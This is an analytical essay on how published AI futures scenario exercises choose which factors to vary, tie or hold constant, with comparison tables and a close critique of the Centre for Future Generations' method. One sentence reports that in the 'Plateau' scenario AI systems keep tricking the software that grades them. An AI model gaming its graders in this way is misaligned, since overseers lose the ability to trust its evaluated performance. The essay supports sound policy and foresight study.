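# What AI Futures Scenarios Vary and What They Hold Fixed

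## What a scenario exercise is and the ways it can treat a variable

A scenario exercise is a published set of imagined futures, or one branching story, meant to inform decisions rather than to predict. Governments, think tanks and companies now write them about artificial intelligence. For instance, the UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) described five possible paths for AI up to 2030, and its follow-up, *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), presented an updated set of five.

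Scenario exercises are mainly used to test policies. Officials ask how a policy would fare in each future, and revise or drop it if it fails in some of them. Practitioners call this policy stress-testing, or wind-tunnelling. A policy may pass in every future because it is sound, or because nobody wrote a future in which it fails. To tell which, a reader has to know what changed between the futures and what stayed the same.

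### Scenarios, forecasts and probabilities

Writers on method have never agreed on one definition of a scenario. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, judged that proposing new definitions had not advanced the field, and instead assembled one from parts of existing definitions. Scenarios are easier to distinguish from forecasts. A forecaster projects forward a model of how things work, usually one fitted to past data. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science's method guide for officials, notes that a forecaster can vary an assumption such as GDP growth to get high, medium and low results. The model still assumes that the whole system operates in a fixed way, so it becomes less reliable as the world changes. Scenario writers let the system itself change, describing several different worlds and asking what each would mean for the decision at hand.

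In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) looked back on a decade as a head of planning at Shell and reproduced a major oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. The forecast gave a range, but demand in 1984 still fell far outside it.

The method grew out of thinking about nuclear war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn described hypothetical wars, with estimates of casualties and, as FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts, accounts of how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards. Wack, then at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's approach and tried it on business. The two uncertainties in France were how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would liberalise an oil regime that favoured national companies. In 1970 Wack combined two outcomes for each into four scenarios, and by 1973 Shell was recommending the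 technique to the whole group.

Most scenario authors decline to say how likely each future is. According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, the first generation of planners, at Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy GBN, firmly opposed attaching probabilities to scenarios and convinced most of their successors. They argued that managers should prepare for every scenario, and that a ranking tempts them to prepare only for the most likely one. They also argued that probabilities must add up to one over a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and that four or five stories about a distant date don't make up such a list.

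Adding uncertain details to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely, even if they make it more convincing. If a scenario adds ten details to its basic premise, and each has an 80% chance of being right given the premise and the details before it, the full scenario has only about a tenth of the premise's probability (0.8 to the tenth power is 0.11).

Practitioners still disagree about whether to use probabilities. Some favour Bayesian probabilities, which are degrees of belief that openly include assumptions and expert judgement. Cross-impact analysis requires probabilities because it estimates how one event changes the chances of others. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, takes the opposite approach. He modifies the usual workshop method so that participants come to expect surprises, and reports that this worked in a controlled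 experiment with a simulated exercise.

Shell did not follow this rule strictly. Wack writes that one family of the 1972 scenarios emerged as the most likely outcome, and that the planners wrote a second family largely to show managers how implausible their business-as-usual view had become. The planners called one scenario in the second family "three-miracles" because it required three very unlikely things to happen at once. Scenario writers may therefore have an opinion about which future is likely even when they give no percentages.

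### Three ways to build a set of futures

A factor is anything about the imagined world that could turn out in more than one way. Several factors come up often in work on AI. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. State capacity is a government's ability to decide on, staff, carry out and enforce a policy in time. Authors may also consider how well open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, keep up with other models. A critical uncertainty is a factor that authors choose to vary because they judge it both important and hard to predict.

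The classic way to build scenarios is the two-axis grid. In the version that the Government Office for Science teaches, workshop participants list the drivers of change in their field and chart each one by importance and certainty. They keep the drivers that are both important and uncertain, preferably ten or more, and write an axis for each, describing its two opposite end points. Then they sort the axes into two clusters that should be independent of each other, settle on one axis from each, and cross the two to make four quadrants. The group writes a scenario for each quadrant. Most of the uncertainties they kept have no axis of their own in the final grid.

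Wack was dissatisfied with his French grid for a different reason. He found that combining obvious uncertainties gave Shell only obvious and conflicting strategies, and that the grid was useful because it helped the planners see what to study next.

Morphological analysis handles more factors. Analysts list every combination of the factors' values and remove those they judge inconsistent or uninteresting. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives an example with seven factors of six values each, which makes 279,936 combinations. That is too many to review one by one, so analysts check pairs of values instead. Seven factors make 21 pairs of factors, each with 36 pairs of values, so analysts make 756 judgements. If two values cannot coexist, they remove every combination that contains both.

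Ritchey allows three grounds for striking out a pair of values: a logical contradiction, a judgement that the pair is highly implausible in practice, and a normative constraint, which analysts should use with care and label as such. This typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. Even 1% of 279,936 is about 2,800 combinations, and a published exercise contains perhaps five. The rest are discarded combinations, meaning sets of values that the method allowed but the exercise left out. The UK guide recommends keeping the combinations with the strongest or most interesting mutual effects. This is a sensible way to choose stories, but it leaves a good deal to taste. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis for its AI scenarios.

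The third way to construct a scenario exercise is to write a single story that splits into different endings at one event or decision, called the branch point. *AI 2027*, from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, is an example. This form gives readers a continuous chain of causes, which a grid rarely offers. The tradeoff is that everything before the branch is the same for all endings, and any later differences result from the branch.

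### The World Economic Forum's four futures

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a clear example of a grid. It draws on workshops with chief strategy officers and other experts, and sets its futures in 2030. The first axis, AI advancement, is the pace and scale of progress in AI's capability and autonomy, and runs from incremental to exponential. The second, workforce readiness, is the availability of skills that prepare workers for an AI-driven economy, and runs from limited to widespread.

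In Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially and the workforce is prepared for it. Global growth nears double digits, many occupations disappear, and some workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees". In The Age of Displacement, AI advances just as fast but the workforce is unprepared. Technology takes over more than half of all tasks, and close to 90% in the most exposed sectors, while too few people can retrain for the new occupations that appear. In Co-Pilot Economy, AI advances more slowly and skills are widespread, so firms use AI mostly to assist people and productivity rises steadily. In Stalled Progress, AI advances slowly and the workforce is unprepared. AI erodes more occupations than it eliminates, and many displaced workers move into less protected service and gig work.

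A reader can lay the four side by side, using the two axes and four other factors from the narratives.

| Future | AI advancement | Workforce readiness | AI investment | Worker displacement | Inequality | AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Boom | Up | Wider | Lag behind the technology |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Boom | Up, on a mass scale | Wider | International efforts in deadlock |
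| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | Bust | Up | Wider overall, slightly narrower among mid- and high-skilled workers | Vary widely between jurisdictions |
| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Bust | Up | Wider | Tighter in many places, little harmonisation |

The last three columns hardly change. In all four futures AI displaces more workers than today, inequality widens, and governments fail to agree on common rules for AI. Some further things are the same although no column shows them:

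- AI keeps improving. The slow end of the axis is steady progress, and no future has a halt.
- No future describes artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the board, as having arrived by 2030.
- No future contains a war between major powers.
- The date is 2030, and the economic indicators are worldwide unless the Forum notes otherwise.

### Four treatments of a factor

AI advancement is a varied factor, meaning that it takes different values in different futures independently of the other factors. We can check this by finding two futures that differ in AI advancement but agree on the other main factor, workforce readiness. Supercharged Progress and Co-Pilot Economy both have a skilled workforce but differ in how fast AI advances. Workforce readiness is also varied, because Supercharged Progress and The Age of Displacement have the same pace of AI advancement but differ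 in how prepared workers are.

AI investment also changes from future to future, but only in step with AI advancement, which makes it a tied factor. Two factors are tied when anyone who knows the value of one can always name the value of the other, as is the case in the Forum's set. Capital spending on AI passes $1.3 trillion over 2025–2030 in Supercharged Progress and keeps rising in The Age of Displacement, while both slow-AI futures follow a mid-2020s crash in the value of AI companies. The set leaves out combinations that are not hard to imagine, such as a crash followed by rapid AI progress, or investors continuing to fund disappointing models until 2030.

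There is a respectable argument for tying. A summary by Futurescreening (2015) of a study of Wack's papers attributes to him the view that moving one variable by itself is mere sensitivity analysis, because in the real world no variable ever moves alone. Investment and progress plausibly do feed each other. Other ties are harder to explain. In Supercharged Progress, competition from open-source models keeps AI agents cheap, while in The Age of Displacement a handful of "state-like companies" control the models, the computing power and the data. AI advances exponentially in both, and the Forum gives no reason why the skills of the workforce should decide who owns the models. (It does list a "winner-takes-all" dynamic among the risks of Supercharged Progress, so the contrast is not absolute.)

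A declared constant is a factor that the authors say has the same value in every future. The Forum's year, 2030, is a minor example. A more important one comes from Wack, who states that the first four scenarios he showed to Shell's top managers all assumed that oil-producing governments would take more tax after a renegotiation due in Teheran in 1975.

A good reason to hold something constant is that it is what Wack called a predetermined element, an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, in the foothills, and some days later in the cities downstream. When an author declares a constant, readers can ask what event makes it predetermined.

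Nobody can ask that about an unstated constant, a factor that has the same value in every future without the authors saying so. A reader can find one by listing what each future contains on the factor, as in the table, and, if the entries match, checking whether the scope, method or assumptions acknowledge it. Widening inequality is an unstated constant. The Forum presents it inside each future as a result of that future's own events, so only a side-by-side reading shows that it happens every time. It could be a finding, because both fast and slow AI might widen the gap, but it could just as easily be something the workshop participants already believed. No model produced it. The Forum explains that it inferred the direction of its indicators from the narratives and from similar research, for illustration only.

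An assumption repeated in every future is easier to notice than one left unstated. When no future mentions a factor, or all of them keep it in the background, readers tend to assume it will stay as it is today. The jobs paper comes close to this with relations between states. It mentions strategic rivalry and restrictions on computing power in places, but none of its futures depends on relations between the great powers breaking down or improving. The World Economic Forum clearly considers geopolitics important, since its page for the series, *Scenarios for the Global Economy*, lists geopolitical volatility as one of the two dimensions of the Forum's companion paper, *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025). Similarly, the jobs paper's closing advice describes the convergence of AI and robotics as "a critical uncertainty", but none of the paper's axes covers it.

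### When a constant is a fault

Any set of scenarios has to fix most of the world, because the number of futures multiplies with each factor that varies independently. Two factors with two values each give four futures, three give eight, and the ten uncertainties that the UK guide suggests as a starting list would give 1,024, more than anyone would read. In a set of four or five futures, then, nearly every variable must be held constant or tied to another, and a constant is not in itself a fault. It is a fault only if the recommendation no longer follows once it changes.

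The World Economic Forum ends with nine "no-regret" strategies to "help businesses prepare today for any scenario". One is to run small, cheap experiments and scale what works. That would be reasonable advice for 2035 as well as 2030, and whether or not inequality widened, so holding the date and widening inequality fixed does no harm here. Another strategy, investing in collaboration between people and AI, looks doubtful even within the Forum's own scenarios, since in The Age of Displacement the opportunities for people and AI to complement each other dry up by 2030.

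Treating geopolitics as a constant weakens the Forum's advice. The Forum advises firms to diversify their AI tools and infrastructure, to avoid depending on one provider, only under The Age of Displacement, the future in which outages and geopolitical restrictions on computing power destabilize whole economies. But governments could cut each other off from chips or models at any speed of AI progress and any level of skills. A firm would therefore want a second supplier in all four futures, and the advice belongs on the no-regret list, which omits it. The Forum's "any scenario" covers only combinations of its two axes.

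Shell's planners turned one such constant into a variable. Wack recounts that in one family of the 1972 scenarios, they timed a disruption of the oil supply to coincide with the Teheran talks of 1975. The date matters a great deal to a company's preparations because an oil shock does different harm in a boom than in a recession. In the 1973 scenarios, which preceded that October's oil embargo, the planners conceded that they did not know when the disruption would come, and they simulated it before, during and after the next downturn. As a result, Shell prepared for a much more serious economic decline than it would otherwise have expected.

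## Which variables recur across published exercises

The easiest way to spot a factor that an exercise holds fixed without saying so is to find another exercise that varies it. Comparing several exercises also shows which factors authors in this field usually vary and which they usually hold fixed. The comparison is only useful if the reader chooses the exercises by a rule and records them all in the same way. Without a rule, readers may be tempted to pick famous exercises or ones whose conclusions they like.

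### Choosing the exercises

An exercise qualifies for the table below if it contains at least two futures and was published in 2025 or 2026 by a government, an international body, a think tank or an AI company. The table is limited to these publishers because they write to influence policy, and to these years because older exercises may treat as uncertain things that have since happened. An exercise with only one future can't show which factors vary.

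That last condition excludes some prominent work. *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Predd, Chessen and Smith, reports on simulations at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants respond to a single scenario that combines a national crisis with a step towards transformative AI. Titles are a poor guide to what qualifies. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* states in its summary that it "does not present full scenarios", and instead projects AI capability over 36 months. Other publications present full scenarios but call them "trajectories", "visions" or "futures".

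Both of the UK Government's sets fall inside the window, but the second uses the same method and nearly the same uncertainties as the first. Counting both would give one office two votes, so only the newer set goes in. That leaves eight exercises:

- The UK Government's 2026 set has five futures, meant for use in any department.
- Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, describe four rates of AI progress.
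- The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each.
- Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five futures. Their report follows a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.
- Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*, from the federal government's foresight organisation, has four futures about everyday life.
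- The World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs are the ones described above.
- Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, describe eight geopolitical outcomes.
- *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one story with two endings.

### A systematic review in a neighbouring field

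Academic reviewers choose their material by a similar rule, on a larger scale. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) examine what computer scientists use scenarios for. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 with any of twelve phrases, such as "speculative design" or "what-if scenario", in the title or abstract. They added four papers by hand from one conference, for a total of 555 records.

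Reading the abstracts removed 436 publications. Of these, 183 did not describe imagined futures; they often used "scenario" to mean a test condition, such as one for a self-driving car. Another 167 were not full research papers. Reading the remaining 119 in full removed 60 more, which left 59.

About two such papers a year appeared from 2015 to 2020, and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59, and all but one of those 21 date from 2022 or later. Barnett and colleagues sorted the papers by the purpose their authors gave:

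| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what users and other affected people need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technology futures | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore reactions to novel technologies | 5 |

Stress-testing a policy is not on the list, although some papers in the largest group gather views that could inform policy. The review covers only research papers, so it could not have included any of the eight exercises above, and its numbers are weak evidence of which factors governments vary. Its method is more useful here, because the 59 papers used six different names for what Barnett and colleagues consider one technique. Anyone searching for policy exercises under "scenarios" alone will miss many of them.

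### The coding rule

The coder marks in the table only what the document states. The coder first reads the summary, scope statement, method and limitations, where authors normally state what they hold fixed. The coder then checks the scenarios to see what changes, and should note the supporting page beside each mark.

The rule excludes guesses about what authors had in mind. Pavel and colleagues surely know that artificial general intelligence would affect employment, since their introduction quotes an estimate that AI could automate 400 to 800 million jobs by 2030. But they don't use jobs as an axis or list them among their limitations, so the mark is "unstated".

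To test whether a factor is varied, the coder compares pairs of futures, as above with the Forum's set. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, have two futures in which people control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Two or more such systems compete in one future and only one exists in the other, so the number of leading developers is varied. The coder marks a factor as tied if it changes only as a consequence of another, even without the exact match described earlier.

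A factor counts as a declared constant only if it appears by name. Pavel and colleagues warn that their interviewees were mostly AI experts, and that the scenarios may therefore stress technical matters "above other potential factors". They don't name those factors, so none of them counts as declared. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list variables that they have mostly not factored in, including the public's attitudes to AI and "public administration capacity". Any other factor that stays the same across the futures is an unstated constant, even if no future mentions it. A factor is still marked as an unstated constant if it appears only as a passing detail in one narrative, because nobody can test a policy against a detail that has no counterpart in the other futures.

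Some cells are open to argument:

- The UK authors leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policies. Leaving out policy is not quite the same as holding state capacity fixed. But capacity cannot matter in a world without policies, so the table has "declared".
- Public trust is a sub-question of the UK's adoption axis, with no score of its own. In Slow Burn, the UK future with the least adoption, public opposition helps to explain why. The mark is "tied".
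- Adoption appears on Cass-Beggs and da Mota's list of variables left out, yet they assume that people use AI more when they can control it, and they rely on that when choosing futures. The mark is "tied" here too.
- Whatever differs between the two endings of *AI 2027* differs all at once, so nothing in its row can be "varied", not even alignment, which is the most important difference between them.

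It helps to have a second person fill in the table without seeing the first version. Barnett and colleagues had two people screen the same abstracts in rounds of 50 until their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reached 0.94 out of 1. One person then screened the remaining 355 alone.

### The table

In the column headings, "pace" means how fast AI capability grows, "openness and concentration" means how many developers lead and whether outsiders can get their models, and "rivalry" means competition or conflict between states over AI. "Declared" and "unstated" are short for declared constants and unstated constants.

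| Exercise | Pace | Openness and concentration | Rivalry | Alignment | Adoption and jobs | State capacity | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | Declared | Tied |
| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD | Varied | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Centre for Future Generations | Varied | Varied | Varied | Varied | Tied | Unstated | Tied |
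| Cass-Beggs and da Mota, CIGI | Varied | Varied | Tied | Varied | Tied | Declared | Declared |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Tied | Unstated | Unstated | Tied |
| World Economic Forum | Varied | Tied | Unstated | Unstated | Varied | Tied | Tied |
| Pavel and colleagues, RAND | Declared | Varied | Varied | Tied | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| *AI 2027* | Tied | Tied | Unstated | Tied | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
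| **Exercises that vary it** | **5** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **2** | **0** | **0** |

Of the 56 cells, 17 are varied, 14 are tied and 25 are constant. Only 4 of the constants are declared; the other 21 are unstated.

Fifteen of the 17 "varied" marks are in the first four columns, which cover the technology, the firms that build it and the states that compete over it. Only the UK Government and the World Economic Forum vary adoption and jobs. No exercise varies state capacity or public opinion.

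The OECD row inflates the number of unstated constants, since it accounts for six of the 21. Hobbs and colleagues set out to describe how far AI capability might advance, and these omissions are not a flaw for that purpose. Without their row, 15 of 49 cells are unstated constants, and the last two columns still have no "varied" mark. Re-marking the doubtful cells doesn't change much either. For example, treating trust as a separate factor in the UK set would raise the number of "varied" marks for public opinion from zero to one.

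Authors vary pace more often than any other factor, but some don't vary it. Pavel and colleagues want to study the consequences of artificial general intelligence, so they assume that it is possible and will be transformative. In all four of Policy Horizons Canada's futures, AI is already part of ordinary life.

The Policy Horizons Canada exercise is the only one besides *AI 2027* that varies no factor. Its four futures cover surveillance, relationships, accountability and work, and all of them could come true together in the same world. That makes them good for finding problems, but a policy that works in all four has been tested against only one set of background conditions.

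The exercises differ most on rivalry, which three vary and four hold constant without saying so. In the Centre for Future Generations' set, the Diplomacy and Arms Race scenarios both start with the computing power used for training growing 3.25 times a year, but states reach an agreement in Diplomacy and escalate in Arms Race. A reader of the Forum's jobs paper could ask how each of its recommendations would do under agreement and under escalation.

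In the state capacity column, only the World Economic Forum's futures differ much, although authors evidently know that the factor matters. The Centre for Future Generations says on its methodology page that the socio-economic scenarios used in climate research reminded it to consider "governance capacity". Yet none of the parameters it lists, including those it considered and set aside, measures how well governments function. In the World Economic Forum's futures, state capacity results from other factors. In Stalled Progress, for example, governments expand their labour policies but cannot carry them out because budgets are empty and public trust is low.

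### How the remit predicts the axes

The commissioning body's job largely explains which few factors authors choose from a long list. Canada gives the cleanest comparison, because two parts of its federal government worked on AI futures at about the same time. The Privy Council Office co-hosted a workshop of about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose futures that would highlight "novel and salient issues for national security policy". They vary capability, control and the number of leading developers. Policy Horizons Canada, which writes for decision makers across government, varies none of these. It describes a school that tracks children's fidgeting and an insurer that sets premiums with a faulty algorithm, but does not cover rivalry between states.

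The World Economic Forum's two axes match two concerns of the chief strategy officers who helped write its scenarios. When the Forum asked that group which trends would most affect business over the next five years, 72% picked the commercialisation of AI and other emerging technologies, and 24% picked talent shortages and workforce change. The choice of axes also depends on the question being studied, since the Forum's companion paper does give geopolitics an axis.

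One axis in RAND's report is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) empowers the United States, its adversaries or neither, or whether AGI development stops. The report comes from RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which aims to advance the security of the United States and its allies. Hobbs and colleagues describe each of their scenarios with indicators the OECD had already built to score AI capability. The UK Government's scenario set, made for all policy areas, has the most axes of the eight.

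The Centre for Future Generations fits less well. It is a European body, and its key takeaways raise concerns about the EU's economic security and sovereignty. But two of its nine core parameters are about the United States and China alone, and none is about what Europe does by itself. The EU appears in the parameters only as one party to a possible global agreement.

Eight cases are too few to establish a pattern, and anyone can find a link between a mandate and an axis after seeing both. A fairer test is to read the commissioning body's mission statement and write down the axes one expects before opening the report. If the guess is right, the axes may reflect the body's responsibilities more than what is most uncertain in AI. Barnett and colleagues quote a 2006 remark by the futures scholar Cynthia Selin that "in the end scenarios are always selective and political".

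The choice of participants may also help explain why no exercise varies public opinion. Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people, mostly AI experts. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government. The UK Government drew on more than 70 experts for its first set and commissioned a study of public perceptions of the scenarios. Computing researchers involve outsiders far more often, in 56 of the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed. But 21 of those papers used the lightest form of participation, asking people for rankings or feedback, and in 19 of the 21, experts alone had written the scenarios. People consulted only after the scenarios are written have no chance to suggest public opinion as a variable.

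### Limits of the sample

Six of the eight exercises are linked through people who read or helped with each other's work. The Centre for Future Generations thanks both CIGI authors for their feedback, along with two members of the AI Futures Project, a RAND researcher, and Hobbs and Docherty, who later wrote the OECD paper. Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups at the CIGI workshop. A variable's recurrence in several of these exercises is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than the same number of separate judgements would be.

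All eight exercises are in English and come from organisations based in Europe or North America, none of which is an EU institution or an AI company. People from elsewhere did contribute. The OECD paper acknowledges the delegations of Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, among others, and the Centre for Future Generations thanks experts from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation.

The gap matters most for the rivalry column, where the United States and China are the main rivals and Western authors decide what both countries do. A Chinese exercise might well treat American export controls as the critical uncertainty and leave unstated an assumption that Western authors vary. A small trading state such as Singapore might vary access to foreign models and hold its own administrative competence fixed. These are guesses that only actual documents can settle. Good places to look include Singapore's Centre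 for Strategic Futures, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the policy institutes attached to Chinese ministries and universities. Searches should be in the local language and include words such as "outlook", "foresight" and "roadmap". Each new exercise then gets a row under the same coding rule, and the first check is whether either of its last two columns is marked "varied".

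## How variables are dropped before the scenarios are written

Most scenario authors say little about the factors they dropped. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the eight publishers compared above, has a methodology page that lists the factors it started with, gives a reason for each one it dropped, and states the rules it used to remove combinations. Readers can check these choices against the full scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

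The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025. The team began with 25 factors, cut them to nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. It reduced these to about ten storylines and published five scenarios with two endings each.

### From 25 factors to nine

A factor made the long list if a change in it could alter major decisions, such as where investors put billions or what goes into an international agreement. The Centre calls this decision relevance. It then tested for causal independence, which meant keeping factors from the middle of the causal chain. It dropped a factor as "upstream" if it mattered mainly by making other factors more or less likely, and as "downstream" if it mostly followed from them. Nine remained:

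| Factor | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably complete office-type tasks of more than five steps, of the kind common in low-to-average paying jobs |
| Automated AI research | Agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse that would kill over a million people, cost over 100 billion or shift an election result by over 3% |
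| Scalable alignment | Developers know how to make AI share their goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations |
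| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched huge projects to beat the other to a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on the most advanced models |

The Centre says that it prints all 25 original factors, but its tables contain 22: these nine, ten upstream and three downstream.

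The team had to drop some factors, since 22 yes-or-no factors would make about 4.2 million combinations. But every factor on the long list had already passed the test of decision relevance, so the team itself had judged that each of the 13 it dropped could change a major decision.

### What happened to the dropped factors

Six of the 13 matter most for policy. Most of them come back in the stories as events. (FrontierAI is a fictional American company.)

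| Dropped factor | Threshold | Reason for dropping it | Where it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public backlash | Over 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress completely | Upstream: makes a halt or a safety agreement more likely | Public alarm pushes governments to cooperate in Diplomacy |
| Discontinuous takeoff | A developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month | Upstream: mostly raises the chance of misalignment | Nowhere |
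| Taiwan crisis | China moves against Taiwan and severely disrupts the supply of AI chips | Upstream: could cause a recession, slow AI training and fuel an arms race | Invasion or blockade, in Arms Race only |
| Job loss | AI raises US unemployment by at least five percentage points | Downstream: depends largely on how autonomous AI is | Job losses in every scenario except Plateau |
| Data wall breached | Developers find at least five times more useful training text | Upstream: without it, progress would stall | The unbreached wall is the premise of Plateau |
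| Good information security | Leading companies can stop non-state thieves from taking their models | Upstream: leaks help open models and China | China steals FrontierAI's models in Arms Race |

The other upstream factors were widespread belief that AI is conscious, a global recession, an end to chip shortages, a company crossing its own safety threshold without safeguards, and the 2024 US election. The other downstream factors were rapid adoption of AI and a military advantage large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

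A dropped factor that returns as an event is a tied factor, because it appears only alongside the other conditions of its story. An official can therefore test a plan for chip shortages against a Taiwan blockade during an AI arms race, but not against one in a world where AI has stalled. This is a loss because most of the reasons China might have for invading do not depend on AI, and the Centre for Future Generations, in its background evidence, cites forecasters who put the chance of an invasion before 2035 at 30%. The case for calling the crisis upstream is also weak. The Centre says that if China's main aim were the chips, it would probably act as a last resort, out of fear of falling behind in AI. That would make the crisis a consequence of the AI race, which is how the stories treat it.

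The threshold for public backlash is so high that the answer would nearly always be "no". Even a fierce backlash would not meet it if it were confined to Europe and America. The same background evidence includes a survey in which 83% of people in China expected AI to do more good than harm.

The reason given for dropping discontinuous takeoff addresses only part of its effect. If a company reached superintelligence within a month, rivals would have no time to catch up and governments would have no time to negotiate, so at least two more of the nine factors would be affected. Even in Take-off, the fastest scenario, the leading companies have nearly automated their research by summer 2028, and superintelligent agents reach the market around the end of that year. A policy that takes three months to put into force is therefore not too slow in any of the scenarios.

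The Centre has a better case on job loss, since unemployment clearly depends on what AI can do. But it concedes that automated research captures this only "partially", and in its Take-off story unemployment rises most where labour protection is weak. A labour ministry would want to compare two futures in which firms use equally capable AI but lose different numbers of jobs, and the method does not produce such a pair.

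The team also applied its causal test unevenly. It dropped public backlash because backlash affects the chance of a safety agreement. Yet it justified keeping guardrails partly by saying that misuse affects the chance of an arms race or a treaty, and it kept open-weight models because they would "radically increase the probability of large-scale misuse". By the same reasoning, both are upstream too. The team seems to have kept factors it thought dangerous or important in themselves, which is sensible but isn't the test the Centre describes.

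### From 512 combinations to ten stories

The team next ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers, and published four rules:

- No future has both unsolved alignment and no automated AI research, because misalignment matters less when AI is less capable.
- No future has a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead without a multilateral agreement.
- No future has an escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research.
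- No future has powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.

The rules on alignment and rivalry together allow five of the eight combinations of the three factors they mention. The front-runner rule allows seven of eight, and the open-weight rule three of four. No rule restricts the factor for economically useful agents, so both of its values remain. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 of the 512 combinations, so the rules remove 59%.

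This is a light cut for morphological analysis. The Centre says that Norwegian security planning influenced its choice of the method, and *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) describes that work. The planners set out four factors: who might threaten Norway, with what goal, by what method and with what means. The values of these factors made 768 combinations. Checking 176 pairs of values left 12 combinations, a cut of more than 98%, and the planners merged these into six classes, from "strategic attack" to "criminality". They removed only combinations that were logically contradictory or highly implausible, and they meant the six classes to cover every external threat that remained.

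The Centre made most of its selection after applying the rules. The team sorted the 210 combinations into clusters, decided in discussion which scenarios were "must-have", and merged variants that did not change a story's implications. The UK Government also relied partly on expert judgement to turn six uncertainties into five stories. The Centre acknowledges that its grouping lost some nuance and that others might judge plausibility and relevance differently. It says it does not offer its approach as a method for others to replicate.

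Even the rules contain judgements that are easy to miss. The alignment rule removes slow-AI futures in which alignment is unsolved, so it keeps only those in which developers have solved it. But in Plateau, AI systems keep tricking the software that grades them, and nobody finds a general method for aligning them. The team probably meant that alignment does not matter in slow-AI futures, but a yes-or-no scheme cannot express that.

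The front-runner rule depends on the meaning of "narrow lead", which the Centre defines in two opposite ways. In its table, a narrow lead means that the United States is less than a year ahead of China. In its explanation of the rule, it means at least a year. The rule makes sense only with the table's definition, since an American company cannot be a year ahead of everyone and less than a year ahead of China. Unless there is a multilateral agreement, the rule also removes futures in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, because the United States then has no lead, which counts as less than a year. None of the ten endings has a Chinese developer clearly in front.

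The Centre justifies the rivalry rule by saying that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the rapid gains of automated research. But in its own Arms Race story, the US president starts a secret state-backed project in 2026, after an AI model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and China responds with its own. AI agents don't dramatically speed up the research until late 2027. If governments can start racing before AI automates research, they could also race and find that it never does. The set does not include that future, although anyone proposing a national AI project should want to test the project against it.

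The ten storylines changed again after outside experts read the drafts. Arms Race originally ended in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was just as plausible, so the Centre added one as a second ending. It also revised an ending of Take-off after Chinese companies released competitive open models. The Centre considered attaching likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. The main page introduces the scenarios using just two variables, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development.

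### The missing future for open-weight models

The open-weight rule differs from the other three because the Centre does not call the futures it excludes unlikely. It accepts that open models could become as capable as closed ones. It says it left out the case without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Johansen uses neither of these grounds. The normative ground is the closest of Ritchey's three, and the Centre was at least open about its choice.

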